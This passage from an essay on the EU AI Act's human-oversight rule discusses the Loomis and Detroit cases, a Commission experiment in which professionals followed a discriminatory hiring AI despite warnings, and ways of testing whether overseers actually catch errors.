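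Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that scores are useless if they never change a sentence, and that if they do, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

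Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the overseer. After a wrong facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their superiors had chosen the system. A recruiter could be in a similar position under the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions.

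The final Act addresses some of this criticism. Article 14 is one of several requirements, and it particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the others. A provider therefore can't excuse an inaccurate system by saying that a recruiter checks its output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border control, so it might not have applied in a case like Detroit's.

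Green's first objection still applies, because Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible but does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### Overseers who knew that the system discriminated

Nobody has been able to study overseers working under the high-risk rules, because the rules do not apply yet. But the European Commission's research centre had already run an experiment on a similar kind of oversight, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, both with and without help from AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

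The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. They used the results to train the AI systems. In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The better the chosen applicant had done, the more the professional could earn.

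About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told the people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so they could see when an applicant gained points for being male.

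These professionals had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew about the system's main fault, could interpret its output and were free to overrule it. Yet they followed the discriminatory system as often as others followed the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Some people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

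Money may explain part of this. The generic system was more accurate in the researchers' checks (for hiring, 91.3% against 84.5%), so people who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Real recruiters would also have to worry about breaking the law, but their employers reward good hires too, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

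The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the tool argument that has little to do with understanding. Premise 4 is that a person with operating knowledge notices a problem in time to correct it. The participants had been warned in advance, yet many still did not correct the problem. An overseer also needs a reason to act and some idea of when to do so. Participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

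The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may perpetuate it. Removing gender from the system's data helped women more than warning people about a system that used gender.

### Testing the overseers

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it may work if institutions test it, and Green would agree with much of this. He wants agencies to justify in writing their need for an algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. He also thinks better design may help, for example by having people decide before they see the recommendation. Without evidence that the oversight works, Green would not let an agency use the algorithm, whereas a defender might say that a weak human check is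 better than none. That is true only if the agency would have adopted the system without the check.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways of testing. Checklists are simple, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. Experiments measure what overseers actually do, but they cost more and their results may not apply in other settings. A checklist could confirm that the recruiter has taken a course, has permission to overrule the system and knows where the stop button is. The professionals in the Commission's experiment might well have passed a similar one. According to IAPP, teams often do even less and assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough.

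An experiment would work much like the trials with doctors. The employer could mix 40 deliberately flawed shortlists with 160 sound ones, using old applications so that no real candidate suffers. If recruiters rejected 10 of the flawed shortlists and 16 of the sound ones, the employer would know that they catch a quarter of such flaws and wrongly reject a tenth of sound shortlists. It could then change the screen, give the recruiters more time or stop using the system. The employer would need to repeat the test when the provider replaced the model.

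A company that hires five people a year can't run such a test. The provider could run it instead, with recruiters from several of its customers, and publish the result in the instructions for use. An employer would learn more from the share of errors that recruiters caught than from a reminder that they should stay alert.
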